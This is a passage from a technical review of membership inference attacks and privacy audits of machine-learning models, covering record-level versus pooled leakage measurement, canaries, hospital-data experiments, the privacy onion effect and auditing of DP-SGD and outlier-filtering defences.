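### The "name and shame" counterexample

Aerni and colleagues designed a deliberately bad defence, "name and shame", to show that averaging attack success over people can hide a complete leak about one of them. It picks one person in advance and outputs 1 if that person is in the training data and 0 otherwise. The output reveals that person's membership with certainty and nothing about anyone else.

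A tester who pools all the records will hardly notice the leak. The attack's true positive rate can exceed its false positive rate by at most one divided by the number of records, which for 50,000 records is 0.002 percentage points. Adding more people to the dataset would make the defence look even better without making the named person any safer. Reporting the true positive rate at a low false positive rate does not help, because that rate is still a share of all members.

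### The experiment with 20,000 models

Real models also expose some records far more than others. Aerni and colleagues used 20,000 CIFAR-10 models, each trained without any defence on a random half of the 50,000 training images. Each image was a member for 10,000 models and a non-member for the rest. They used 64 models as LiRA's reference models and attacked the other 19,936.

One study analysed the same LiRA attack scores in two ways. The pooled analysis took one model at a time, applied a single threshold to all 50,000 images, and averaged the results over the models. In this analysis, LiRA found about 4% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The record-level analysis took one image at a time and set a threshold that gave the same false positive rate for that image across the models. The true positive rate for the most exposed image was 99.9%.

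The most exposed images included people labelled "truck", a bird on a car, a boat on land and an aeroplane without wings. A model cannot predict such labels from general patterns, so its confidence depends heavily on whether it trained on the image.

With 25,000 members per model, the pooled figure means that the attacker correctly identifies about 1,000 images as members and wrongly identifies about 25 others. It does not show whether the attacker identifies the same images every time, so it cannot be used to judge how safe any one person is.

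*Towards Measuring Membership Privacy* (2017) had already scored each record separately, measuring an attack's accuracy on each one over 200 attacks. That is far too few attacks to measure a false positive rate of 0.1%.

### Canaries as a cheaper substitute

Few developers can train thousands of models, so Aerni and colleagues propose testing canaries that are about as exposed as the most exposed real record. They used 500 canaries and 64 models for each defence. Each canary was in the training data of half the models, and the other 49,500 images were in all of them. Each model served as the target once, with the other 63 as reference models. This produced 32,000 guesses, 16,000 of them about non-members, so a false positive rate of 0.1% meant 16 errors.

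Choosing the 500 most exposed real images would not work as well as using randomly mislabelled ones. In the 20,000-model experiment, the pooled true positive rate for those 500 images was 63%, because exposure drops quickly after the first few. The rate for randomly mislabelled images came close to the 99.9% measured for the most exposed real image.

Good canaries must also have little effect on one another. If a tester planted hundreds of pictures of boats on land, the model would learn that boats can be on land, and each picture would become less exposed. Random wrong labels avoid this because there is no pattern to learn.

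The right canary depends on the defence. Wrong labels don't affect an encoder trained without labels, so for self-supervised learning Aerni and colleagues planted ImageNet images, which look unlike the CIFAR-10 images in the training set.

SELENA needed a more carefully designed attack. Its developers had proved that its group of models leaks nothing about a record if the final model queries the group only on that record. But suppose the training data contains a mislabelled photograph and a near-duplicate of it. When the final model queries the group on the near-duplicate, some of the models that respond were trained on the mislabelled photograph and return its wrong label. The true positive rate was 13.8% for mislabelled canaries alone and 52.7% for mislabelled canaries with duplicates. The duplicate was present only half the time, which kept the rate near 50%. When every model's training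 data included a mislabelled copy of each canary, the rate was 99.7%, although Aerni and colleagues found no such pairs in the real dataset and do not consider that test entirely realistic.

The table compares a standard test, which uses LiRA on random images, with a test that uses canaries and the strongest attack in the paper. Both columns give the true positive rate at a 0.1% false positive rate.

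| Training method | Standard test | Canaries and adapted attack | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAMP | 2.1% | 28.5% | 88.3% |
| RelaxLoss | 2.2% | 74.1% | 88.9% |
| SELENA | 6.8% | 52.7% | 93.1% |
| Self-supervised, SimCLR | 5.8% | 40.6% | 88.2% |
| Self-supervised, MoCo | 2.0% | 65.0% | 88.4% |
| DFKD | 1.3% | 72.2% | 92.4% |
| DP-SGD, medium accuracy | 0.7% | 2.7% | 88.3% |
| DP-SGD, high accuracy | 2.2% | 9.5% | 91.1% |
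| DP-SGD, very high accuracy | 4.8% | 63.2% | 91.8% |
| No defence | 13.4% | 100.0% | 94.5% |

The standard test understated leakage from the five empirical defences by factors of 7 to 56. It also ranked them incorrectly. DFKD looked the safest but was the second worst, after RelaxLoss, when tested on canaries.

Averaging accounts for most of the difference. The tests of RelaxLoss, SELENA and DFKD used LiRA in both columns, so the whole increase for those defences comes from the choice of records. For MoCo, the adapted attack raised the rate from 2.0% to 23.6%, and the canaries then raised it to 65.0%. A tester who had only improved the attack would have missed most of the leakage from every defence in the study.

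### DP-SGD as an empirical defence

The DP-SGD models in the table have no useful privacy guarantee because Aerni and colleagues tuned them for accuracy, which left ε above 3,000 for the medium-accuracy model and above 100 million for the high-accuracy one. The DP-SGD models still leaked much less than the empirical defences of similar accuracy. HAMP, the defence that leaked the least on canaries, leaked ten times as much as the medium-accuracy DP-SGD model. The original evaluations of the five defences missed this because none of them compared the defence with a DP-SGD model more than 80% accurate.

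The advantage disappears at higher accuracy. Raising accuracy from 91.1% to 91.8% increased the true positive rate from 9.5% to 63.2%. Aerni and colleagues suggest a model may have to memorise some unusual images to classify similar ones correctly.

The DP-SGD results are open to the same doubt as the original claims for the other defences. Aerni and colleagues tried mislabelled images, ImageNet images and random noise as canaries and reported the highest rate. But they knew of no attack adapted to DP-SGD that beats LiRA when the attacker sees only the finished model. Someone may still find a stronger attack, and with ε above 3,000 the formal guarantee is too weak to rule one out.

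The study also covers only one dataset. CIFAR-10 contains mislabelled images, so a mislabelled canary is a fair stand-in for its most exposed image, but it might overstate the leakage from a dataset whose labels experts have checked. Jälkö and colleagues point out more generally that real records may be more or less exposed than canaries, so they prefer to attack real records.

### Near-perfect attacks on individual patients

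Knolle and colleagues did this with seven hospital datasets: two of chest X-rays and one each of mammograms, skin photographs, retinal images, electrocardiograms and emergency department records. The datasets range from about 16,500 to about 418,000 records. For each dataset, they trained 200 models with about 1.5 million parameters each. They trained each model on a random half of the patients and took precautions against overfitting.

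Choosing by patient matters because one person may have several similar scans. If the tester chooses individual scans at random, a model that did not train on one scan has often trained on another from the same person, so the "in" and "out" models behave alike. In early trials, Knolle and colleagues found that this made patients with several similar records look safer than they were.

Each record's AUC is calculated from its "in" and "out" curves. A patient's score is the highest AUC among their records, since recognising one scan is enough to show that the patient took part. Fitting curves takes far fewer models than counting rare false positives, and the study took only about 900 hours on one A100 processor.

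Every dataset contained a small group of highly exposed patients, and attacks on some of them were near-perfect. Neither the pooled AUC nor the pooled true positive rate revealed these patients, even at a false positive rate of 0.01%.

The highest of many scores can look like leakage purely by chance. If a record leaks nothing, its AUC has a standard error of about 0.04 when measured with 100 models trained on the record and 100 trained without it. The highest of 400,000 such scores would usually be only about 0.7, so chance does not explain scores near 1.

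However, "near-perfect" here means an AUC of at least 0.95, a lower standard than the 99.9% for the CIFAR-10 image. If the two curves have equal spread, an AUC of 0.95 corresponds to a true positive rate of only 22% at a 0.1% false positive rate.

**Model size.** Knolle and colleagues then trained larger networks on the skin photographs. The table gives the share of patients for whom the AUC was at least 0.95. The dataset does not identify patients, so each photograph is counted as a different patient.

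| Network | Image size in pixels | Share with near-perfect attacks |
|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-2 | 64 × 64 | 0 |
| WRN-40-4 | 64 × 64 | 1 in 10,000 |
| ViT-B/16 | 64 × 64 | 1 in 1,000 |
| ViT-B/16 | 128 × 128 | 1 in 10 |

In this dataset, one in ten is about 1,600 photographs. Knolle and colleagues attribute the trend to model capacity, but the largest jump came from giving the same type of network larger images. The ViT-B/16 network was also pretrained on more than 14 million other images. The experiment therefore shows that a more powerful system can expose many more people, but not that model capacity is the cause.

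The larger networks also diagnosed the skin photographs better, so a hospital would have a reason to use them. On one of the chest X-ray datasets, attacks again worked better on larger models, but the ViT networks leaked more than the WRN networks and were less accurate.

Among the most exposed 1% of emergency records, records from Black patients were 31% more common than in the whole dataset, and those from patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes, were 126% more common. Mammograms with findings suspicious of cancer were almost 13 times as common among the most exposed as in the whole dataset, although the models were trained only to predict breast density. Small groups tended to be over-represented, but the correlation with group size was only weak to moderate, so rarity probably doesn't fully explain their exposure.

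Knolle and colleagues also trained models with differential privacy on the electrocardiograms and mammograms. Stricter guarantees lowered the scores of the exposed patients. Except for some patients at ε = 1, attacks stayed within the limit for a single record, even though many patients had contributed several records. The researchers conclude that fully protecting every patient requires a guarantee for each patient rather than each record.

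They also attacked two published chest X-ray models using RMIA with one existing reference model, which others had trained on X-rays from a third source. The attack needed no training and no graphics processor, and its pooled AUC was 0.61 against one model and 0.65 against the other.

This experiment is weaker evidence of leakage than the others. The members came from one hospital's dataset and the non-members from another's, so the attack may have partly detected differences between the hospitals' images. The standard membership inference game rules out such differences. Knolle and colleagues acknowledge that the scores are not comparable with standard ones, but argue that a real attacker would face the same mixture.

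### Averaging over training sets

A record-level score is still an average, because each of the tester's models trains on a different random selection of the other records. A patient may be an outlier in one selection and ordinary in another. Guépin, Krco and colleagues (2024) argue in *Lost in the Averages* that a developer should measure the risk in the dataset actually used. They keep the rest of that dataset fixed, replace the target record in half the training runs, and otherwise vary only the network's random starting values.

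The two methods were compared on a CIFAR-10 classifier with 10,000 training images, and a record counted as high-risk if its AUC was above 0.8. The usual method missed 40% of the records that were high-risk in the fixed dataset. For Synthpop, a program that generates synthetic data, the usual method missed 94% of high-risk records in a dataset of 1,000 people.

The underlying errors are smaller than these percentages suggest. The typical difference in AUC was only 0.07 in both tests, but many records were close enough to the 0.8 threshold for a small change to move them across it. The percentages also count only records that the usual method underrated, not those it overrated.

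Jälkö and colleagues object to the usual method for the opposite reason. They argue that training sets drawn from one limited pool vary too little. By their reasoning, a fixed dataset would exaggerate an attack's success even more.

The disagreement is about what the attacker knows. Jälkö and colleagues consider an attacker who does not know who else is in the training data and is therefore uncertain about how the other records vary. Guépin and colleagues want to measure the risk from one particular release. They also tested an attacker who knows every other record, as differential privacy assumes. That knowledge raised the average AUC from 0.601 to 0.792 when the dataset was fixed, but did not help much when the dataset varied.

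The correction proposed by Jälkö and colleagues would not overturn the main findings. Each of the 20,000 CIFAR-10 models trained on half of the same pool, so the true variance of the scores is at most twice the measured variance. If the scores follow normal curves with equal spread, doubling the variance would lower the true positive rate for the most exposed image from 99.9% to about 90%. For a patient with an AUC of 0.95, it would lower the AUC to 0.88 and the true positive rate from 22% to about 7%. The most exposed image would remain easy to identify, but the number of patients with "near-perfect" attacks could be considerably smaller than Knolle and colleagues report.

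### The privacy onion effect

A developer who finds exposed records might delete them and retrain the model. Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) tried this on CIFAR-10 in *The Privacy Onion Effect*. They used LiRA to rank all 50,000 training images and removed the 5,000 most exposed.

Before the removal, LiRA found 1.5% of members at a false positive rate of 0.01%. Among the 45,000 images that would remain, it found only 0.1%. The expected rate after retraining was therefore also 0.1%, but the actual rate was 0.6%. Removing the exposed images had exposed others that were previously safe.

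They ruled out several other explanations:

- **Chance.** The ranking was almost identical when they repeated it with a separate set of 100,000 models.
- **A smaller dataset.** Removing 5,000 random images, or the 5,000 safest, left the attack's success nearly unchanged.
- **Spare capacity.** A model might have room to memorise only a certain number of images, so that removing some makes space for others. But when they filled the gap with 5,000 randomly labelled images from CIFAR-100, the remaining images were just as exposed as before.
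- **Duplicates.** The effect persisted after they removed duplicate images.

Their explanation is that an unusual image is safer when similar unusual images are present. On ten images that became much more exposed after the removal, the attack's average membership advantage rose from 0.42 to 0.80. Removing only the 25 most influential images for each of the ten, instead of all 5,000, produced more than half of that increase.

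Deleting exposed records reduced the attack's success by more than half and lowered accuracy by at most two percentage points. But deletion does not provide a formal guarantee, and the test results, like per-instance ε values, are valid only for the exact dataset tested. Carlini and colleagues point out that an attacker could make a chosen person easier to identify by having other records deleted. A standard differential privacy guarantee holds for every dataset, so it does not have this weakness.

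### Whether a few outliers should set the score

Some researchers reply that a handful of exposed records is a small risk and should be reported as one. *Towards more accurate and useful data anonymity vulnerability measures* (2024) argues that an attack is less attractive if it identifies few members or if many of the records it flags are not members. Jebreel and colleagues warn that measuring privacy with membership inference can lead developers to overestimate the risk and give up accuracy for protection they do not need.

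This argument is reasonable for an attacker who wants to identify as many people as possible, but less convincing for an insurer or a neighbour interested in one person. Such an attacker may be able to tell in advance whether the attack will work, because the reference models show how far apart the "in" and "out" curves are for that person's record.

The argument about wrong accusations also depends on whether one uses the pooled success rate or an individual's. Suppose one candidate in a hundred is a member. At the pooled CIFAR-10 rates of 4% true positives and 0.1% false positives, 29% of the attacker's accusations would be right. At the rates for the most exposed image, 99.9% and 0.1%, 91% would be right. A low pooled score can make an attack look unreliable even when it is reliable for a particular person.

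Knolle told Physics World, in *Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought*, that privacy "that only works on average has little meaning". Mammogram data support this view for medicine. Exposing a mislabelled photograph of a truck harms nobody, but the most exposed mammograms come disproportionately from women with suspicious findings.

Memorisation can also harm patients without any attacker. In *Memorisation bias in medical AI*, Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) trained models on patients' past records and tested them on the same patients' later ones. Whether a model had trained on a patient's history made little difference to most predictions, but for some records it shifted the predicted probability of a condition by more than 70 percentage points. When patients returned with a new condition, models trained on their earlier records were more likely to miss it.

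The pooled score is still useful for estimating how many people an attacker could identify in total. *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) argues that the true positive rate at a low false positive rate fits European data protection law, where the test is whether someone is "reasonably likely" to be singled out. But people are singled out individually, and the pooled rate can be 4% even when some people are almost certain to be identified and others face almost no risk. Developers should therefore publish the distribution of record-level scores, as Knolle and colleagues do by plotting the share of patients above each score. If membership in the dataset is sensitive, the decision to release the model should depend on the upper end of that distribution.

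### What would settle how much a test misses

A tester can measure the error from averaging by training thousands of models on one dataset, working out the true positive rate for each record, and comparing the results with those of a test that needs less compute. The 20,000-model experiment did this for CIFAR-10, and showed that a pooled test misses almost all the leakage from the most exposed image, while a test with mislabelled canaries misses very little. Repeating the experiment on a hospital dataset would show whether canaries work as well there, and how many of the patients with a high AUC an attacker could identify at a low false positive rate.

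Such an experiment should also train on two different shares of the pool. Comparing the results lets a tester isolate the variation in scores from the choice of training data, and so apply the more precise correction that Jälkö and colleagues propose. A tester who wants to measure the risk from one particular dataset can instead keep that dataset fixed, as Guépin and colleagues do.

Few developers have the computing power to do this for every model. *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* (2026) proposes a score that identifies likely high-risk records without training additional models. A developer could then use the available computing power on those records. The method is intended as a first filter, and the paper describes measuring the privacy loss of individual records as an open problem. A developer using such a filter should also test some of the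 records it marks as safe, because otherwise nobody would notice the exposed records it misses.

No experiment can measure exactly how much leakage a weak attack misses, because the best possible attack is unknown. If skilled testers who fully understand a defence repeatedly fail to break it, that is some evidence that it is safe. SELENA is a reason for caution, because its developers had considered near-duplicates and judged the dangerous kind unlikely to exist, but Aerni and colleagues found examples in CIFAR-10.

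Only a proof can put an upper limit on the leakage that an attack test misses. At μ = 1.57, the true positive rate can be at most 6.4% at a 0.1% false positive rate, so a test that finds 2% for the most exposed record has missed at most 4.4 percentage points. For the high-accuracy DP-SGD model, with ε above 100 million, the test found 9.5% and the proven limit is practically 100%. The true rate could be anywhere between the two, and lowering the limit requires finding out how much the proof overstates the leakage.

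## How far formal bounds overstate leakage

When researchers attack models trained with DP-SGD, they usually find much less leakage than the proven ε allows. The proofs may be loose, so that developers add more noise than they need, or the attacks may be weak, and a better one would find more leakage. In *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*, Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020) used privacy audits to measure the gap. If an audited lower bound comes close to the proven ε, there is little room left to improve either the proof or the attack.

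### How a privacy audit works

A typical audit has six steps:

1. The tester chooses a dataset and a canary, such as a blank image with an arbitrary label.
2. The tester trains many models on the dataset alone and equally many on the dataset plus the canary, with fresh random noise each time.
3. An attack scores each model, often by the model's loss on the canary, and says "in" if the score passes a threshold.
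4. The tester counts how often the attack says "in" for each kind of model. This gives the true and false positive rates for that one record.
5. The tester allows for chance by taking a lower confidence limit on the true positive rate and an upper one on the false positive rate. The usual method, Clopper–Pearson, uses exact binomial probabilities.
6. The tester puts these limits into the formula ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR).

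Suppose a tester trains 500 models with the canary and 500 without it, and wants 95% confidence. The attack flags 250 of the models trained on the canary and none of the others. The observed ratio of the true positive rate to the false positive rate is infinite, but the actual false positive rate could still be above zero. If the 5% allowance for error is split equally between the two rates, the true positive rate is at least 45.5% and the false positive rate is at most 0.74%. The lower bound on ε is then ln(0.455/0.0074), or about 4.1. A single false positive would reduce it to 3.7.

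A perfect attack would do little better. Its limits would be 99.3% and 0.74%, which certify an ε of only 4.9, even if the developer had added no noise and the true ε were infinite. Certifying each additional unit of ε takes about 2.7 times as many models. A perfect attack would need about 11,000 models of each kind to certify ε = 8, and about 81,000 to certify ε = 10.

The problem is worse for real attacks on noisy training, where much of the gap between proven and audited values can come from the small number of runs, even when the proof is exact and the attack is the best possible. For example, a single noisy release with μ = 1 has an exact ε of 4.38 at δ = 0.00001. To observe that value directly, the attacker needs a threshold so extreme that they guess "in" about once in 19,000 runs with the record and once in two million without it. At thresholds that can be measured with 500 runs with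 the record and 500 without it, even the ideal attacker would typically certify an ε of only about 1.2.

### Two statistical shortcuts

Nasr, Hayes and colleagues found a way to need fewer runs in *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023). They assume that the training procedure's trade-off curve is Gaussian, so that one point on the curve determines the rest. The tester uses the same confidence limits to calculate

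μ ≥ Φ⁻¹(1 − FPR) − Φ⁻¹(1 − TPR),

and then converts μ to ε. In the example with 250 correct answers and no false alarms, μ is at least 2.33, which corresponds to an ε of about 12 at δ = 0.00001. The same models certified only 4.1 directly. For a perfect attack, the highest possible result rises from 4.9 to about 32.

Modi and colleagues warn that this conversion is only a heuristic when the true curve is not Gaussian. They prove that the curve can stop being Gaussian when the program samples records at random for each step, or when the developer releases only the final model. Private training often involves both. The error can be large for some mechanisms, such as randomised response with an ε of 1.10, where the Gaussian conversion would give an ε of about 6.2. Gomez and colleagues found that DP-SGD is usually much closer to Gaussian, but their calculation is for an attacker who sees every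 step.

Another shortcut is to try many thresholds and report the one that gives the highest lower bound. Some thresholds give a high bound by chance, so the reported bound no longer holds with the stated confidence. Dorseuil, Muthu Selva Annamalai and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias*, simulated 10,000 audits of a mechanism whose true μ was 2. With 10,000 scores of each kind, the reported lower bound exceeded the true value in 19.4% of audits, although the stated confidence allowed only 5%.

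Testers can avoid this by choosing the threshold on one set of models and calculating the bound on another, but this leaves fewer models for the calculation. If the tester in the worked example set aside half the models, a perfect attack would give a bound of 4.2 instead of 4.9. Dorseuil and colleagues suggest splitting the scores into five parts. The tester chooses a threshold on each part in turn, calculates a bound from the other four at a stricter confidence level, and reports the highest of the five bounds. In their simulations, the bounds from this and the other valid methods exceeded the true value in fewer than 0.5% of audits. Corrected bounds are therefore cautious, and the true leakage may be well above them.

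### Wide gaps in early tests

Jayaraman and Evans (2019), in *Evaluating Differentially Private Machine Learning in Practice*, trained logistic regression models and small neural networks on 10,000 records, with ε from 0.01 to 1,000. They ran shadow-model and loss-threshold attacks and compared the membership advantage with Yeom and colleagues' limit of e^ε − 1, which is uninformative above ε ≈ 0.69 because it exceeds 1, the maximum possible advantage. At ε = 1,000, the highest advantage against a CIFAR-100 network was 0.40. An attacker could achieve the same advantage against a mechanism with an ε of only 0.85.

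This is weak evidence that the proofs were loose. The attacks averaged their scores over ordinary records, so they could have missed a few that were badly exposed. Developers could not simply choose a smaller ε, because at ε ≤ 1 the CIFAR-100 networks had less than 10% of an ordinary network's accuracy.

Jagielski and colleagues looked for a canary that would be easier to detect. A backdoor, an image with a pattern stamped in one corner and a wrong label, was the obvious choice, but clipping gradients makes it much harder to detect. On Fashion-MNIST, the lower bound on ε certified with the backdoor was at most 0.11, even when training clipped the gradients but added no noise and so had no finite formal guarantee.

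Their own canary, ClipBKD, makes a small effect easier to detect. They place it along the direction in which the training images vary least and give it the label the model considers least likely. The other images affect the model little in that direction, so the canary's influence stands out even after clipping. They can also plant k copies and divide the resulting bound by k.

ClipBKD's lower bounds were about ten times higher than those from earlier attacks, and within a factor of about ten of the proven ε. Better accounting had already made the proven ε more than 1,000 times smaller than the simplest analysis gave. Jagielski and colleagues concluded that further theoretical work could not bring another improvement on that scale. Weak canaries do not explain all of the remaining factor of ten. Even an ideal attacker with 500 models of each kind would typically certify an ε of only about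 2 for a Gaussian procedure with ε = 8, without the Gaussian conversion.

### What the attacker sees and plants

The size of the gap depends heavily on the threat model. Modi and colleagues classify audits by what the attacker can see and what the attacker can plant. A full-history attacker sees the model after every training step, while a final-model attacker sees only the finished one. Some attackers can plant only records, such as images, while others can plant gradients, which means choosing exactly how the canary would change the model at each step. Standard proofs for DP-SGD cover the strongest combination, a full-history attacker who plants gradients.

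*Adversary Instantiation* (2021), by Nasr and colleagues, audits DP-SGD against six attackers with different powers. The most limited uses an ordinary membership inference attack, and the most powerful modifies gradients directly. The most powerful attacker was included to check the audit method. If the audit had fallen well short of the proven limit even with that attacker, a low result for a weaker one would have been weak evidence about the proof. Modi and colleagues credit this paper and the 2023 paper with the first nearly tight audits.

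Developers often publish only the final model, and researchers have proved that withholding the intermediate models greatly reduces leakage in some cases. Two more audits tested whether this helps in the worst case. In *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2024), Annamalai and De Cristofaro started training from worst-case initial parameters and showed the attacker only the final model. In *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model* (2025), Cebere, Bellet and Papernot gave the attacker the initial and final parameters and let the attacker insert crafted gradients into training.

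### Auditing in one training run

Training hundreds of models is impractical for a large network. In *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (2023), Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski proposed an audit that needs only one. The tester prepares many canaries, flips a coin to decide whether to include each one in the training data, and trains the model. The attacker guesses "in" for the canaries with the highest scores and "out" for those with the lowest, and may skip the rest.

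If training is ε-differentially private with δ = 0, each guess is right with probability at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε), or 73% at ε = 1. The tester finds the smallest ε at which the number of correct guesses would be plausible. With 95% confidence, ε is at least 3.5 if all of 100 guesses are right, and at least 5.8 if all of 1,000 are. The calculation is valid even though all the scores come from the same model. Mahloujifar and colleagues (2025) obtained higher lower bounds on ε from the same kind of test by using the trade-off curve.

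The canaries can interfere with one another, however. Dagréou, Dorseuil and colleagues (2026), in *Detectability without Interference*, explain that similar canaries have similar effects on the model. If one is absent, the other may teach the model much the same thing, so its absence is harder to notice. In linear regression, they show exactly when adding one canary leaves the loss on another unchanged. If x₁ and x₂ are the inputs of the two canaries and X is the matrix of training inputs, the condition is

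x₁ᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x₂ = 0.

They use this result to design canaries for neural networks. They start with training records that strongly affect their own scores but hardly affect one another's, then adjust them so that the network's internal representations of them point in unrelated directions. These canaries gave higher leakage estimates than earlier designs for one-run audits and took up to 100 times less computation to make.

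One-run audits still miss a great deal when the attacker sees only the final model. Modi and colleagues planted 500 mislabelled images in CIFAR-10 and trained with a proven ε of 10, but the audited value was 0.20.

### Six audits compared

Dorseuil and colleagues re-ran six audits, keeping each attack but correcting the choice of threshold. The "original" columns use each paper's own method of choosing the threshold, and the "corrected" columns use the best of the valid methods. All figures are averages over 16 repetitions.

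| Audit | Attacker | Original, proven ε = 1 | Corrected, proven ε = 1 | Original, higher ε | Corrected, higher ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jagielski and colleagues | Plants records, queries final model | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.94 of 8 | 1.10 of 8 |
| Nasr and colleagues, 2023 | Plants gradients, sees every step | 0.54 | 0.04 | 6.83 of 8 | 5.38 of 8 |
| Steinke and colleagues | One run, sees model's internals | 0.55 | 0.36 | 3.57 of 8 | 3.1 of 8 |
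| Mahloujifar and colleagues | One run, sees model's internals | 0.70 | 0.47 | 5.18 of 8 | 4.39 of 8 |
| Annamalai and De Cristofaro | Worst-case start, queries final model | 0.63 | 0.16 | 9.14 of 10 | 8.06 of 10 |
| Cebere, Bellet and Papernot | Plants gradients, sees first and last models | 0.72 | 0.49 | 7.11 of 8 | 6.60 of 8 |

Jagielski and colleagues had already chosen their threshold correctly, and a better valid method raised their result. The correction lowered all the others.

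At the higher values of ε, three of the corrected audits reach between 67% and 83% of the proven value. This is strong evidence that the standard proof does not greatly overstate leakage to powerful attackers. At ε = 1, the corrected results are much less convincing because the effect of one record is small compared with the random variation between runs. For Nasr and colleagues' audit, the corrected value is close to zero.

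Four of the six audits also use the Gaussian conversion, so their results still depend on the Gaussian assumption after the threshold is corrected. Annamalai and De Cristofaro used 500 models of each kind, too few to certify more than 4.9 without that assumption. Their corrected value of 8.06 is evidence of a nearly tight proof only if the curve for the final model is close to Gaussian.

The results for the strongest attacker also help show how accurate the audit is. Numerical accountants can calculate ε almost exactly for an attacker who sees every step, so an audit estimate below that value mostly reflects the audit's limits. For an ordinary attacker who plants images and sees only the final model, lower estimates might come from weak audits, lower leakage, or both.

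### Filtering outlying records

Modi and colleagues (August 2026) made the gap much wider by changing DP-SGD so that known audits detected almost no leakage, while the proven ε stayed the same.

After every pass through the data, their program gives each record a score, usually the size of the largest coordinate in its gradient, and drops the five highest-scoring records in each class. Over 100 passes, this removes 8.3% of MNIST's training images and 10% of CIFAR-10's. Canaries tend to have unusually large gradients, so the program drops them early, before the model memorises them.

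Modi and colleagues prove that filtering does not weaken the guarantee by showing that two neighbouring datasets remain neighbours afterwards. Suppose three records have scores of 9, 7 and 4, and the program drops the highest, leaving 7 and 4. If the target record is added with a score of 8, the program still drops 9 and keeps 8, 7 and 4. If the target's score is 10, the program drops the target and keeps 9, 7 and 4. In both cases, adding the target leaves exactly one extra record after filtering.

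Each record's score must depend only on that record and on a model already trained privately. If the program compared records with the average gradient, the target could change every record's score and the proof would fail. The example also shows why the guarantee does not improve. When the target's score is 10, the record with a score of 9 stays in training only because the filter dropped the target instead, so the target can still affect the model after its removal.

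Modi and colleagues audited the filter at a proven ε of 10, using 200 models of each kind. They used both statistical shortcuts, which usually raise the audited values.

| Canary | MNIST, DP-SGD | MNIST, filtered | CIFAR-10, DP-SGD | CIFAR-10, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank image | 3.71 | 0 | 0.46 | 0 |
| Mislabelled image | 2.45 | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0 |
| Image altered to fool the model | 3.03 | 0 | 1.14 | 0.07 |
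| ClipBKD | 3.46 | 0 | 2.93 | 0 |

The filter reduced accuracy by 1.5 percentage points or less in 24 of 25 comparisons, across several datasets, networks and values of ε. The exception was a dataset of shopping records at ε = 10, where test accuracy fell from 87.7% to 83.1%.

The results for CIFAR-10 are less stable than they appear in the table. In two further tests with a blank image and apparently the same settings, the audited values were 0.36 and 0.43 with the filter, hardly lower than the 0.46 without it. In three of the 25 comparisons, the audited value rose slightly after filtering, which Modi and colleagues attribute mostly to chance. The reduction is clearer on MNIST, where an audit with 1,000 models gave 4.01 without the filter and 0.09 with it.

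That larger audit also shows how much the shortcuts matter. The figures below all come from the same models, and the ranges depend on how many models the testers set aside to choose the threshold.

| Method | DP-SGD | Filtered |
|---|---|---|
| Both shortcuts | 4.01 | 0.09 |
| Gaussian conversion, threshold chosen on separate models | 1.86 to 2.87 | 0 |
| Direct conversion, threshold chosen on the same models | 1.44 | 0 |
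| Neither shortcut | 0.13 to 1.16 | 0 |

Without the shortcuts, the audit confirms at most 12% of the proven ε for the same models, rather than the 40% suggested by the first row. Modi and colleagues advise against taking reported audit values at face value unless the testers corrected for trying many thresholds or justified not doing so. They used the shortcuts themselves to match earlier work, but also published the figures without them.

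### Lower leakage or blind audits

Modi and colleagues give two possible explanations. Filtered training may really leak less than the proven bound, or existing audits may fail to detect the leakage.

Several attempts to defeat the filter support the first explanation. Optimising a canary to keep its gradient below the filter's cut-off delayed its removal from about the sixth of 100 passes to the seventeenth at most, and the audited value after filtering was 0. Another attempt used the label-only attack that Aerni and colleagues had used against HAMP. Against filtering without added noise, this attack found only 0.95% of mislabelled canaries at a 0.1% false positive rate, compared with 28.5% for HAMP.

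A dropped canary might still be detectable through its effect on other records. Modi and colleagues compared the losses on every other MNIST training image between 500 models trained with the canary and 500 trained without it. No image revealed the canary when they used separate models to choose the image and to calculate the bound. They present this as a test for the privacy onion effect, but both groups of models were trained on the other images, so the test cannot show whether any of those images became easier for an attacker to identify.

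Attacks that plant gradients support the second explanation. Modi and colleagues planted 500 canaries whose gradients pushed the model in one direction and 600 with smaller gradients that together pushed it equally hard in the other. Without the filter, the two groups largely cancelled out. The filter removed the larger gradients and left the smaller ones unopposed, which raised the audited value from 4.43 to 27.26. The Gaussian conversion gives the higher figure when an attack makes no mistakes with 200 models of each kind. This figure does not contradict the proven ε of 10, which covers one record and not a group of 1,100.

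The researchers could not reproduce the attack that plants gradients by planting images instead, because they could not control the images' gradients closely enough. A developer who calculates the gradients privately and publishes only the final model can prevent attackers from planting gradients, but someone may still find a better way to carry out the attack with images.

The evidence shows that filtering protects the kinds of outliers that testers usually plant, but not that it lowers the true ε, which depends on the most exposed record in any dataset. An audit that plants an obvious outlier tests a record that the filter was designed to remove. Records just below the cut-off stay in training, and one of them may now be the most exposed.

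Filtering also removes data from small groups at a higher rate. In a version of MNIST with coloured digits, Modi and colleagues made one colour rare in each class. When the rare colour made up 0.5% of the class, the filter removed every image in that colour. When it made up 25%, the filter removed 3% to 4% of the images in the rarer colour and about 1% of those in the more common one. A hospital using this method might lose most of its data on a rare condition.

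### Wrong proofs and faulty code

An audit can disprove a guarantee, although a weak audit cannot confirm one. If the developer in the worked example had claimed ε = 1, the audited bound of 4.1 would show, with 95% confidence, that the proof or the program was wrong. The developer might have underestimated how much one record can change the result, added too little noise, or sampled the batches incorrectly.

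The audit has to be fairly tight to catch such errors. In the re-run of Jagielski and colleagues' test, training with a proven ε of 8 gave an audited value of 1.10, so the audit would not have caught a false claim of ε = 2 for that program. The same problem arises when developers shuffle their data but quote the guarantee for independent random sampling. Modi and colleagues audited both methods on MNIST with a stated ε of 10 and got direct lower bounds of 1.37 for shuffling and 1.07 for random sampling. Both are too far below 10 to show whether the quoted guarantee was wrong.

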